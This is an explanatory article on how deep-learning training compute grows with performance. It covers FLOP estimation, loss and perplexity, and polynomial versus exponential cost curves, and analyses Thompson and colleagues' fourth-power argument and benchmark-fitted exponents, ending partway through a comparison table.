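# How training compute grows with performance in deep learning

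## What do training compute, performance, and a polynomial or exponential cost curve mean?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning in which a network of many layers adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this adjustment takes. Since the early 2010s, developers have made much of their progress by increasing training compute, and researchers broadly agree that better models need far more of it. They disagree about how fast the amount needed grows and whether that growth is bad news.

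Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, fitted cost curves to published results in image recognition, translation and other tasks, and concluded that progress along the same lines was quickly becoming unsustainable. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, looked at a similarly steep curve in February 2025 and drew a cheerful conclusion. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* lists his claims: a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, but the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. (His "resources" are broader than training compute. They also include data and the compute that runs the finished model, according to PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on earth will be capable of accomplishing*.)

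In computer science, an algorithm has polynomial cost if its running time grows as a fixed power of the size of its input, and exponential cost if each added unit of size multiplies the time by a fixed factor. Computer scientists use this distinction as a rough border between problems that a machine can handle at scale and problems that it cannot. Input size is easy to define for problems such as factoring a number, where it is the number of digits, or planning a route, where it is the number of cities. In deep learning, performance takes the place of input size, and it can be measured in several ways, so "polynomial" and "exponential" have a definite meaning only for a specified measure.

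### Counting compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives two ways to estimate the total for a training run.

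The more direct way is to count the operations in one pass of one example through the network, then multiply by the number of passes. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output. Each connection multiplies a number by a weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two FLOP. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. For every layer, it computes gradients for the weights and for the layer's inputs, and each set takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. Together, the two passes take about three times the operations of the forward pass, or six FLOP per weight.

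A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token counts as an example. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would thus take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule is only approximate. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design underlies today's language models, it gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, based on 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens. Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from the word embeddings, tables of parameters in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token without doing any arithmetic. For newer models that send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active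 experts.

Developers often publish too little for such a count, so researchers estimate compute from the hardware instead. Thompson and colleagues multiply the number of processors by their speed and by the training time, and call the product the hardware burden. This overstates the arithmetic performed, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying by a utilization rate, typically 30–50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI's image model ImageGPT trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on processors with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Its hardware burden is about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and at 30% utilization the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

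Epoch AI considers its best estimates of training compute accurate to within a factor of 3, and its speculative ones to within a factor of about 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. An uncertainty that large matters little when the models being compared span ten orders of magnitude in compute, but it can hide the difference between two cost curves when they span only one or two.

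Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in the Chinese technology press (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 14 million times as much compute as the original Transformer's. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both define frontier models by a threshold in training FLOP, and *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* notes that these thresholds depend entirely on developers' self-reporting.

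Dollars are a poor substitute for FLOP as a measure of computing power because the price of an operation has fallen for decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) makes this criticism of economic studies that measure computing by what firms paid for it. While neural networks grew only as fast as chips improved, the cost of running them stayed roughly level. Then developers began to get extra compute by adding machines, which raises the cost nearly in proportion. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. NoisyStudent, a leading image model of 2019, took about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips for six days.

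Energy depends on the hardware too. Epoch AI estimates the power draw of a training run as the number of chips times the rated power of each, times 1.82 for the servers around them, times a factor for cooling and other building overheads (1.08 in 2025). A chip rated at 700 watts accounts for nearly 1.4 kilowatts. Multiplying the power draw by the training time gives the energy, and a more efficient chip performs more FLOP per kilowatt-hour. A cost curve in FLOP leaves these factors out, so it can describe the learning method separately from the chip market.

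### Measuring performance

Error rate is the share of test items that a model gets wrong. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the model's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which its first five guesses are all wrong. NoisyStudent had a top-1 error of 11.6% and a top-5 error of 1.3%.

Many benchmarks give a score that rises with performance. Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate, so it cannot exceed 100%. An Elo rating, which chess players earn from their results against one another, has no upper limit.

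Developers of language models also track loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each step, the model receives the words so far and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens.

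Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.25. The surprises are 3.00, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the loss, is 1.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 5.4. Spreading the probability equally over about 5.4 tokens each time would give the same loss. A better model that differed only in giving "chocolate" 0.5 would have a loss of 1.46.

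Many words could reasonably follow "I really like", so no predictor can bring the loss to zero. Fitted formulas for loss therefore usually include a floor, called the irreducible loss. The loss above this floor is called the excess loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a language model as a compressor of text, or equivalently a predictor of it, and wants AI companies to share loss as a common measure. Every token of the test text contributes to loss, and measuring it requires no questions or answer key. However, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, when models learn to solve science problems and write code. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*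 (2026) objects that loss changes with the test data and with how a model splits text into tokens. Loss is most reliable for comparing models from the same family on the same text.

### Three shapes of cost curve

Let C be training compute, e the error rate as a fraction, s a score, and k, a and b positive constants estimated from data.

A **polynomial** cost curve has the form C = k(1/e)^a, so compute is proportional to a fixed power of 1/error. This kind of relation is called a power law. Halving the error multiplies compute by 2^a, whatever the starting error. Thompson and colleagues write the curve as Computation = Performance^α, where performance is 1/error.

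If compute is **exponential in 1/error**, then C = k exp(b/e), where C is compute, e is error, and k and b are constants. Each unit added to 1/error multiplies compute by the same factor. Halving the error doubles 1/error, so each halving multiplies compute by the square of the previous halving's factor.

**Exponential in a score:** C = k exp(bs). Each equal step in the score multiplies compute by the same factor. Read the other way, every tenfold of compute buys the same number of points. Chess is the standard case. Thompson and colleagues, in their 2022 study, compared programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points, so a doubling went with about 73. (The computing power there is what a program used while playing, not in training.)

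An invented example shows how much these formulas can differ. Suppose an image classifier has an error rate of 20%, and reaching 10% takes 16 times the compute. All three formulas can match that result exactly, with a = 4 for the polynomial, b = 0.55 for the exponential in 1/error, and b = 0.28 per percentage point for the exponential in accuracy. The table sets the compute at 20% error to 1.

| Shape | Compute at 20% error | At 10% error | At 5% error |
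|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, fourth power | 1 | 16 | 256 |
| Exponential in 1/error | 1 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Exponential in accuracy | 1 | 16 | 64 |

The polynomial lies between the two exponentials. When error falls from 10% to 5%, 1/error rises from 10 to 20, twice its previous increase, so the exponential in 1/error multiplies compute by 256 instead of 16. Accuracy rises by only five points, half its previous gain, so the exponential in accuracy multiplies compute by only 4. At 1% error, the exponential in accuracy requires about 190 units of compute, the polynomial 160,000, and the exponential in 1/error nearly 10^23.

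The exponential curve in accuracy predicts a perfect score at 256 units of compute, which is a good reason to distrust it near the maximum of any bounded score. An exponential cost curve is therefore not necessarily worse than a polynomial one, and which is worse can depend on the choice of score.

Thompson and colleagues caused confusion in a 2020 paper by fitting two different "exponential" models. In one, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error rate by a fixed amount, so compute grows exponentially with accuracy. In the other, each tenfold increase in compute raises 1/error by a fixed amount, so compute grows exponentially with 1/error.

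It is often impossible to tell from the data which shape is right. In the invented example, four units of compute bring the error to 14.1% under the polynomial, 13.3% under the exponential in 1/error and 15.0% under the exponential in accuracy. Real models trained with equal compute differ by more than these gaps for reasons unrelated to compute, such as better design. Thompson and colleagues found that their polynomial and exponential curves fit about equally well but gave very different extrapolations.

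### Reading the plots

On a logarithmic axis, moving the same distance always multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A log-log plot has two logarithmic axes, while a semi-log plot has one, which for cost curves is nearly always the compute axis.

On a plot with compute on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, a polynomial cost curve, in which compute grows as (1/error)^a, is a straight line with a slope of −1/a. For the fourth power, the slope is −0.25, so cutting error by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as much compute. A shallower line means that the same proportional cut in error takes a larger increase in compute. If compute grows exponentially with 1/error, the curve falls at first and then flattens. If compute grows exponentially with accuracy, the curve bends downward more and more steeply towards the amount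 of compute at which error would reach zero.

On a plot with cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis and accuracy on an ordinary vertical axis, cost that is exponential in accuracy appears as a straight line. The polynomial curve levels off below 100%, and the curve that is exponential in 1/error levels off sooner. That curve is straight only if the vertical axis shows 1/error.

Plotting software usually stretches both axes to fill the frame, so a line can run from corner to corner while compute rises a millionfold and the error only halves. Readers therefore have to work out the slope from the numbers on the axes. A straight line on a semi-log plot shows steady progress only per tenfold increase in compute. Some well-known charts are not cost curves. For example, the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 plot loss against each model's date, and Raschka remarked that he would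 still love to see them plotted against training FLOP.

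## Why would compute grow at least as the fourth power of performance?

Thompson and colleagues give a back-of-the-envelope theoretical argument that training compute should grow polynomially with performance, with an exponent of at least 4. Performance here is 1/RMSE, where RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the correct values.

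### The derivation

Let n be the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. Many deep learning models are overparameterised, meaning p is larger than n. NoisyStudent, for example, has 480 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images, or 400 parameters per image. If developers keep their models overparameterised as they collect more data, p has to grow at least in proportion to n.

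As a rule of thumb, training compute is proportional to p × n. When p is proportional to n, training compute is proportional to n².

Extra data reduces error slowly. The average of n noisy measurements has a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements. Thompson and colleagues cite statistical learning theory for the claim that a model's RMSE, in general, falls no faster than this. The data must therefore grow at least as (1/RMSE)², and putting that into n² gives the result:

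C ∝ n² and n ∝ (1/RMSE)², so C ∝ (1/RMSE)⁴

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), an article for a general audience, states that improving performance by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data and k⁴ times the compute. A tenfold improvement therefore needs at least 100 times the data, a model 100 times as large and 10,000 times the compute. Half of the exponent comes from statistics and applies to any model that learns from data, while the rest comes from letting the model grow along with the data.

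In classical statistics, overparameterised models are risky because a model with more unknowns than equations can fit the noise in its training data exactly and then predict badly on new data. Statisticians guard against this with regularisation, which restrains the parameters, usually by penalising large values. Deep learning often works without an explicit penalty. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps and stops early. They call the effect implicit regularisation.

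### A regression with 1,000 candidate variables

To show what flexibility costs, Thompson and colleagues turn to linear regression, which is equivalent to a one-layer neural network with no nonlinear steps. They simulated an outcome that depends on 10 variables out of 1,000 candidates, plus random noise, and fitted four models:

- The oracle model contains exactly the 10 variables that matter.
- The expert model contains nine of them and one irrelevant variable.
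- The flexible model contains all 1,000 candidates and uses least squares, the standard method of minimising the sum of squared errors.
- The regularised model also contains all 1,000, but uses the lasso, a method whose penalty pushes most coefficients to zero.

Averaged over 1,000 simulations, the flexible model needed 1,500 observations and the regularised model needed 175 to match what the oracle model achieved with 15. The expert model learned quickly at first, but its error stopped falling because it lacked a relevant variable. With enough data, the regularised model overtook it.

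Regularisation leaves a much larger gap to the oracle model in compute than in data. If one pass over the data takes p × n units of compute, the oracle model takes 10 × 15 = 150 units, the regularised model 1,000 × 175 = 175,000, and the flexible model 1.5 million. The regularised model needs about 12 times the oracle's data but more than 1,000 times its compute, because every observation still updates all 1,000 coefficients.

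This simulation does not test the fourth power, because it keeps the number of candidates, p, fixed at 1,000. Compute therefore grows only in proportion to n, and once there is enough data, the error of the flexible and regularised models falls roughly as 1/√n. Their compute then rises as the square of 1/RMSE, as the oracle's does. Flexibility multiplies compute by a large constant, but it changes the exponent only if the number of candidates grows with the data.

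### Why the argument depends on regularisation

In plain least squares, RMSE is proportional to √(p/n), so the error doesn't fall if the number of parameters p grows in proportion to the number of data points n. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a model with 1,000 times as many parameters, which needs 1,000 times the data and a million times the compute to keep the same RMSE.

The lasso avoids this problem. Its RMSE is proportional to √(s log p / n), where s is the number of variables that matter, so the error grows only as √(log p) as candidate variables are added. Suppose p equals n and both rise from 1 million to 100 million while s stays the same. Compute rises 10,000-fold, and the error falls by a factor of 8.7, close to the tenfold fall the simple rule predicts. The fourth power therefore holds, up to logarithms, for a model regularised as effectively as the lasso. Thompson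 and colleagues offer this as an analogy for neural networks.

How well the analogy holds depends on the data. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) studied least squares with the number of parameters, p, and the number of data points, n, growing in proportion. When p exceeds n, infinitely many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and they chose the one with the smallest coefficients. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, reaches the same solution if it starts from zero. The prediction error rises sharply as p approaches n, then falls again as p grows past n, a pattern known as double descent.

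The second descent does not always help. If the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the model leaves none out, error is lowest with fewer parameters than observations, and a very large model predicts no better than one that always guesses zero. But Hastie and colleagues show that error can keep falling as parameters are added if the signal lies along a few strong directions in the data and each new variable adds a little information about them. The best regularization penalty then falls to zero when parameters far outnumber observations. They note that neural networks behave this way.

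Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a perfect fit to noisy data still predicts nearly as well as possible. In their setting, the number of directions that do not matter for prediction must be much larger than the sample size, so overparameterisation is essential. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), the effect can differ sharply between Gaussian (bell-curve) data and other data, including when the fit minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, the quantity the lasso penalises. These linear results show that implicit regularisation can happen, and it is a plausible explanation of why large networks predict well, but the results do not establish that every network gets the 1/√n rate as it grows.

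### Do parameters have to grow with the data?

If the number of relevant variables is fixed, the lasso gives no reason to add candidate variables as data accumulates, so the reason for adding them must come from elsewhere.

Smoothness is one possible explanation. A model is smooth if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, and its Lipschitz constant L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting n noisy data points smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is the dimension of the data, compared with about n parameters if the fit need not be smooth.

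The proof first considers a single fixed function. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value over most of the data, so the chance that it matches n noisy labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can express roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². If L is held constant, the number of parameters must therefore grow at least in proportion to the amount of data.

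Bubeck and Sellke compared their rule with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy on slightly altered images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. Their rule predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed, depending on a guess at the data's effective dimension, while the old rule of one parameter per data point predicts only tens of thousands. For ImageNet, their rule gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, which is 10 to 1,000 times more than the networks then trained for robustness had. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

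*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later dropped the assumption about how the data is spread out and concluded that parameters on the order of n may be enough. This lowers the original requirement by a factor of d but leaves the n² step intact. A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only models that fit their training data more closely than the noise allows. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

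Language models are not overparameterised in Thompson and colleagues' sense, because they have far fewer parameters than training tokens. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute example has 100 training tokens per parameter. Training compute still grows as n² if parameters grow in proportion to data, whatever the ratio. With p = n/100, the rule of thumb C ≈ 6pn gives C ≈ 0.06n².

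Controlled experiments suggest that language models use compute most efficiently when parameters and tokens grow roughly in proportion. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) calls the number of tokens per parameter the token multiplier. If parameters and tokens scale equally, the multiplier that gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget is constant for each kind of training text. Developers who choose a larger multiplier need more compute to reach the same loss, but excess loss still falls as a power of compute with about the same exponent.

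Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, explain why parameters and data might grow together even without overparameterisation. They split the excess loss of a simple network into two parts, one from the network being too small to represent the true pattern and the other from having too little data. Their bound on the first falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, and their bound on the second falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. For a fixed compute budget C = p × n, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of examples, the total bound is lowest when the two parts are balanced. Ignoring logarithms, p and n then each grow as √C, and the bound on excess loss falls as 1/√C.

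Their small-scale experiments agree with the theory. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained on up to about 150,000 artificial examples. The best number of parameters grew in proportion to the data at larger budgets but not at smaller ones. The theory assumes an ideal learner that draws the best possible inference from its training data, and it gives only an upper bound on the loss.

The balance changes if a larger network needs more data, as in plain least squares. Jeon and Van Roy compare their bound with one that Andrew Barron published in 1994, under which the best number of parameters grows only as the cube root of compute, and the amount of data as the two-thirds power of compute. This implies that squared error falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of compute, so compute grows as the sixth power of 1/RMSE. Without effective regularisation, then, compute would grow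 faster than the fourth power, even with the best model size.

| How error responds to data | Best growth of parameters | Exponent with performance as 1/MSE | Exponent with performance as 1/RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error grows with p/n, as in least squares | √n | 3 | 6 |
| Squared error falls as 1/n, almost regardless of p | n | 2 | 4 |
| Squared error falls as 1/n, with a fixed model that has not yet reached its limit | none | 1 | 2 |

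### What counts as performance

The table has two columns of exponents because mean squared error (MSE) is the square of root mean squared error (RMSE). Halving RMSE cuts MSE to a quarter, so (1/RMSE)⁴ and (1/MSE)² describe the same growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues' 2020 research brief labels its simulation chart with MSE, and the 2022 revision of the paper labels the same kind of chart with RMSE.

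They also extend the fourth power beyond RMSE to any measure that converges as 1/√n, which they say includes smooth losses averaged over the data, such as cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. This extension overstates the minimum compute needed. In Jeon and Van Roy's setting, excess cross-entropy falls nearly as fast as 1/n, so compute needs to grow only as about the square of 1/excess loss. This result is compatible with the original claim about RMSE, because a small excess in cross-entropy behaves like a squared error, which makes a fourth power in 1/RMSE equivalent to a second power in 1/excess loss.

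Noise in the answers can make the exponent look much larger than it is. The 1/√n rule describes how quickly a model approaches the best possible predictor, which still makes errors if the answers contain noise. Suppose the noise alone gives an RMSE of 0.10, and the model's own error alone gives the same. Squared errors add, so the total is 0.141. By the fourth-power rule, sixteen times the compute halves the model's part, which brings the total down to 0.112. A power law fitted to those two totals has an exponent of about 12. Another sixteenfold increase brings the total only to 0.103, and the exponent fitted to the last two totals is 34.

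Thompson and colleagues estimated exponents of about 9, and later about 12, from ImageNet benchmark records. Those records measure performance by error rate rather than RMSE or excess loss, so the gap between these exponents and 4 may reflect the different measure as well as wasted compute.

### A floor under the cost, or a ceiling?

Computer scientists write O(x⁴) for a quantity that grows no faster than the fourth power of x, and Ω(x⁴) for one that grows at least that fast. The 2020 brief describes a lower bound that "might be as low as O(Performance⁴)", but the correct symbol for a lower bound is Ω, which the 2022 revision uses.

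In their 2021 article, Thompson and colleagues suggest that the gap between the theoretical fourth power and the ninth power seen in practice may mean that better algorithms can be found. That would follow if some method were known to achieve the fourth power on the same task. If the fourth power is only a minimum, there may be no method much better than current ones.

Even as a minimum, the fourth power depends on assumptions about how parameters and error change with the number of training examples, n. If parameters grow as n^q and error falls as n^(−r), compute grows as (1/error)^((1+q)/r). The standard argument takes q = 1 and r = 1/2, which gives an exponent of 4.

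Compute could grow more slowly than the fourth power of performance for several reasons. A model that already has enough parameters for the task can stay the same size while the data grows, so q is 0 and the exponent is 2. Networks that activate only some of their parameters for each example can grow without a proportional rise in compute per example. Experts can remove irrelevant variables before training, as in the oracle model, although a wrong choice leaves the model stuck at a higher error.

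Several factors can raise the exponent above 4. Error often falls more slowly than 1/√n when the data has many dimensions, and a rate of n^(−1/4) would double the exponent to 8. Developers may also train on the same examples repeatedly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) approximates compute as proportional to parameters times examples seen, counting repeats, so each extra pass adds compute. If the number of passes had to grow as √n, the exponent would rise from 4 to 5. Some tasks also seem to require larger models for computational reasons. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) constructs learning problems in which any efficient training method must produce a bigger model than the task requires. Thompson and colleagues do not rule out exponential growth in compute either, and cite weather prediction as a field where it has happened.

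## What did the benchmark records show, and were the projections right?

The fourth power is a theoretical minimum that holds only under certain assumptions. To see how compute grew in practice, Thompson and colleagues collected from published papers each model's score on a standard benchmark and the computing that went into it. The first version of their study, from July 2020, uses 1,058 papers, and the July 2022 revision uses 1,527. The exponents changed a good deal between the two, so it matters which version a figure comes from.

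### The benchmarks and the two measures of compute

The 2020 version fits cost curves to five benchmarks:

- ImageNet tests image classification, and the measure is top-1 error.
- MS COCO tests object detection. A model has to draw a box around each object in a photograph and name the object. Its score, box average precision, depends on how closely its boxes overlap with the ones human annotators drew.
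- SQuAD 1.1 tests question answering, with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles.
- CoNLL 2003 tests named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text.
- WMT 2014 tests translation from English to French. Its score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translator's version.

Thompson and colleagues treat 100% minus the score as the error rate. This is natural for ImageNet but less so for translation, because a translation gets a BLEU score of 100 only if it matches the reference word for word. Even an excellent human translator would have a large "error rate".

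Few papers gave enough detail to work out the compute. The 2020 collection contains 166 ImageNet models, with usable operation counts for 62 and a usable hardware burden for 43. Thompson and colleagues therefore analyzed hardware burden separately from the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which they estimated from the number of parameters when a paper gave nothing better.

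The best-known result of the 2020 version uses operations per pass rather than training compute. Training a model on ten times as many images, or showing it each image ten times as often, does not change its operations per pass.

### The ninth power, and what became of it

For ImageNet, the 2020 version fits this line to 51 models:

log₁₀(error) = −0.51 − 0.11 × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the number of operations per pass as a multiple of AlexNet's. The slope of −0.11 gives an exponent of 1/0.11, or about 9, so halving the error takes about 500 times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take anywhere from about 130 to 15,000 times the compute. Compute explains 43% of the variance in log error. A separate fit to the best-performing tenth of models at each level of compute gave an exponent of 11.

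In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues counted operations over the whole training run, including any pretraining and fine-tuning. Across 80 ImageNet models, the exponent rose to 12.1 (interval 10.6 to 14.1), and compute explained 71% of the variance. At that exponent, halving the error takes more than 4,000 times the compute. The exponent would be expected to rise if developers also trained larger networks for longer or on more images, because counting operations per pass misses that part of the increase.

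The other benchmarks had too few operation counts, so their exponents rest on hardware burden alone.

| Benchmark and measure | Exponent, 2020 version | Models | Exponent, 2022 version | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations | 9 (per pass) | 51 | 12.1 (whole training run) | 80 |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | about 14 | 13 | 10.8 | 104 |
| SQuAD 1.1, hardware burden | 7.7 | 16 | 10.5 | 12 |
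| MS COCO, hardware burden | about 50 | 33 | 16.0 | 20 |
| CoNLL 2003, hardware burden | about 50 | 13 | 37.2 | 12 |
| WMT 2014 English–French, hardware burden | about 50 | 13 | no estimate | – |

An exponent of 50 means that cutting the error by a tenth takes nearly 200 times the compute. The estimate is fragile, though, because all three values of "about 50" come from a slope of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, so the data barely distinguish an exponent of 50 from one of 25 or of several hundred. In the 2022 version, the interval for CoNLL runs from 20 to 200, and Thompson and colleagues call that result preliminary. They dropped translation because the models in their collection differed too little in compute.

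Some of the changes between versions come from differences in method. The 2022 version scores SQuAD by exact match with a reference answer, whereas the 2020 version uses the more lenient F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap. For the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues converted operation counts into most of the 104 ImageNet hardware burdens, using a regression line fitted to the few models that had both. They then used the same line to convert COCO models.

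### Polynomial or exponential?

The 2020 version also tests whether an exponential curve fits better, and concludes that the polynomial explains the data best overall while the exponential remains plausible. The polynomial's advantage is smaller than this conclusion suggests. When compute is measured by hardware burden, the exponential explains more of the variance on ImageNet (48% against 45%) and SQuAD (76% against 68%), while the polynomial explains more on the other three benchmarks, by one to three percentage points. The percentages for the two curves are also not strictly comparable, because one measures variance in the logarithm of the error and the other does not.

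The polynomial and exponential projections, by contrast, differ enormously. The 2020 version projects that cutting ImageNet error from 11.5%, the level at the time, to 5% would take 10^19 gigaflops under the polynomial and 10^27 under the exponential. A gigaflop here is a billion operations, so these are 10^28 and 10^36 FLOP. Reaching 1% error would take 10^120 gigaflops under the exponential.

"Exponential" in these projections means exponential in 1/error, as the appendix lets a reader check. One of its tables relates hardware burden to a variable labelled "error rate", and the coefficients are positive, so error would rise with compute. The column headings of that table and its neighbour appear to have changed places. If the variable is really 1/error, the ImageNet line is:

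1/error = −4.15 + 0.87 × log₁₀(hardware burden in gigaflops)

An error of 11.5% then corresponds to 10^14.8 gigaflops, 5% to 10^27.8 and 1% to 10^119.7, which agrees with the published projections.

The polynomial projection uses an exponent of 14, which comes from the hardware-burden fit on 13 models, rather than the headline exponent of 9. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% divides it by 2.3. Raising 2.3 to the 14th power gives about 120,000, which is close to the published multiplier of 10^5, while raising it to the ninth power gives about 1,800. Combining the headline exponent with the headline projection would therefore mix two regressions whose answers differ by a factor of more than 60.

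The appendix contains one more "exponential" fit for ImageNet, in which error falls by about six percentage points for each tenfold increase in operations per pass, so operations grow exponentially with accuracy. Of all the fits, this one projects the least compute to reach 5% error.

| Fit in the 2020 version | Compute measure | Extra compute to go from 11.5% to 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential in accuracy | Operations per pass | about 12 times |
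| Polynomial, ninth power | Operations per pass | about 1,800 times |
| Polynomial, fourteenth power | Hardware burden | about 120,000 times |
| Exponential in 1/error | Hardware burden | about 10^13 times |

Thompson and colleagues published only the last two as projections.

### Why the records cannot settle the shape

The models cover less than a threefold range of error, from 31% on the fitted ImageNet line at AlexNet's compute to 11.5% for the best model in 2020. The candidate curves nearly coincide over that range. At 1,000 times AlexNet's operations per pass, the ninth-power fit gives an error of 14.5% and the exponential in accuracy gives 13%. Individual models typically miss the line by about a quarter of their error rate in either direction, which is more than the difference between the curves.

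Scatter also affects the estimated exponent. Thompson and colleagues predict error from compute and then invert the slope. Predicting compute from error with the same 51 models would give an exponent of about 4, because the two slopes multiplied together always equal the share of variance explained. The first method is right when the compute figures are accurate and models with equal compute differ in quality, and the second is right when the scatter comes from errors in the compute figures. Both kinds of scatter are present here, since some operation counts are themselves estimated from parameter counts. The 2020 ImageNet data are therefore compatible with any exponent from four, the theoretical minimum, to nine, even before allowing for sampling error. The better 2022 data narrow the range to between about 8.6 and 12.1, which is much stronger evidence that practice was worse than the fourth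 power.

Selective reporting is harder to correct for. The 2022 collection has 785 models across all its benchmarks, but only 114 have a hardware burden figure. Researchers seldom publish large models that do badly, which makes compute look more effective than it is. They also tend to publish small models when they do unusually well for their size, which makes compute look less effective. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

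Wrong or ambiguous labels set a floor on the error rate, and they inflate a fitted exponent just as noise in the answers does. Suppose that 4% of test photographs have labels that no sensible model would predict, and that the remaining error follows a sixth-power law. Cutting total error from 11.5% to 9% would then take about 11 times the compute, cutting it to 5% would take almost 180,000 times, and no amount of compute would cut it to 3%. A polynomial with a floor can look like an exponential in 1/error, because both curves flatten out on a log-log plot of error against compute.

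People score 82.3% on SQuAD's exact-match measure and 91.2% on F1, because two competent readers often mark slightly different words as the answer. The best models had passed both scores by 2020. The 2022 projection for SQuAD estimates what it would take to reach 1% error by exact match, although the human error rate on that measure is nearly 18%.

Newer models use better methods as well as more compute, so a regression on compute alone overstates the gains from compute. In the 2020 version, adding the year of publication to the ImageNet fit left the slope at −0.11. In the 2022 version, it raised the exponent from 12.1 to 15.5, and Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better methods were worth about a tenfold increase in compute.

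### How the projections turned out

Thompson and colleagues offered their projections as a measure of how much more efficient training would have to become, and did not expect anyone to carry out the projected training runs. In that sense the projections are conditional, so a better algorithm does not refute them.

Their 2021 article for a general audience, in a passage that Mind Matters (2021) quotes, extrapolates recent gains to a dated projection, an ImageNet error of 5% by 2025. It adds that training such a model would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. By July 2022 the best top-1 error was 9.0%, from a model called CoCa, down from 11.6% for NoisyStudent two years earlier. That is a fall of about 12% a year, but reaching 5% by 2025 required a fall of more than 15% a year.

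The projected date for 5% error later moved to 2026. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, reports a conference talk in which Gabriel Manso, a co-author of the study, said the same kind of trend would give 5% error in that year and 3% in 2029. He stressed that the limit was the ability to build more powerful computers, not just the time needed to develop new models. The 2021 article had compared the emissions from a model with 5% error to a month of New York's emissions, but the 2024 report makes that comparison for a model with 3% error.

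The revised projections are easier to compare with the originals once both are in FLOP.

| Target | 2020, polynomial | 2022, polynomial | 2020, exponential in 1/error | 2022, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
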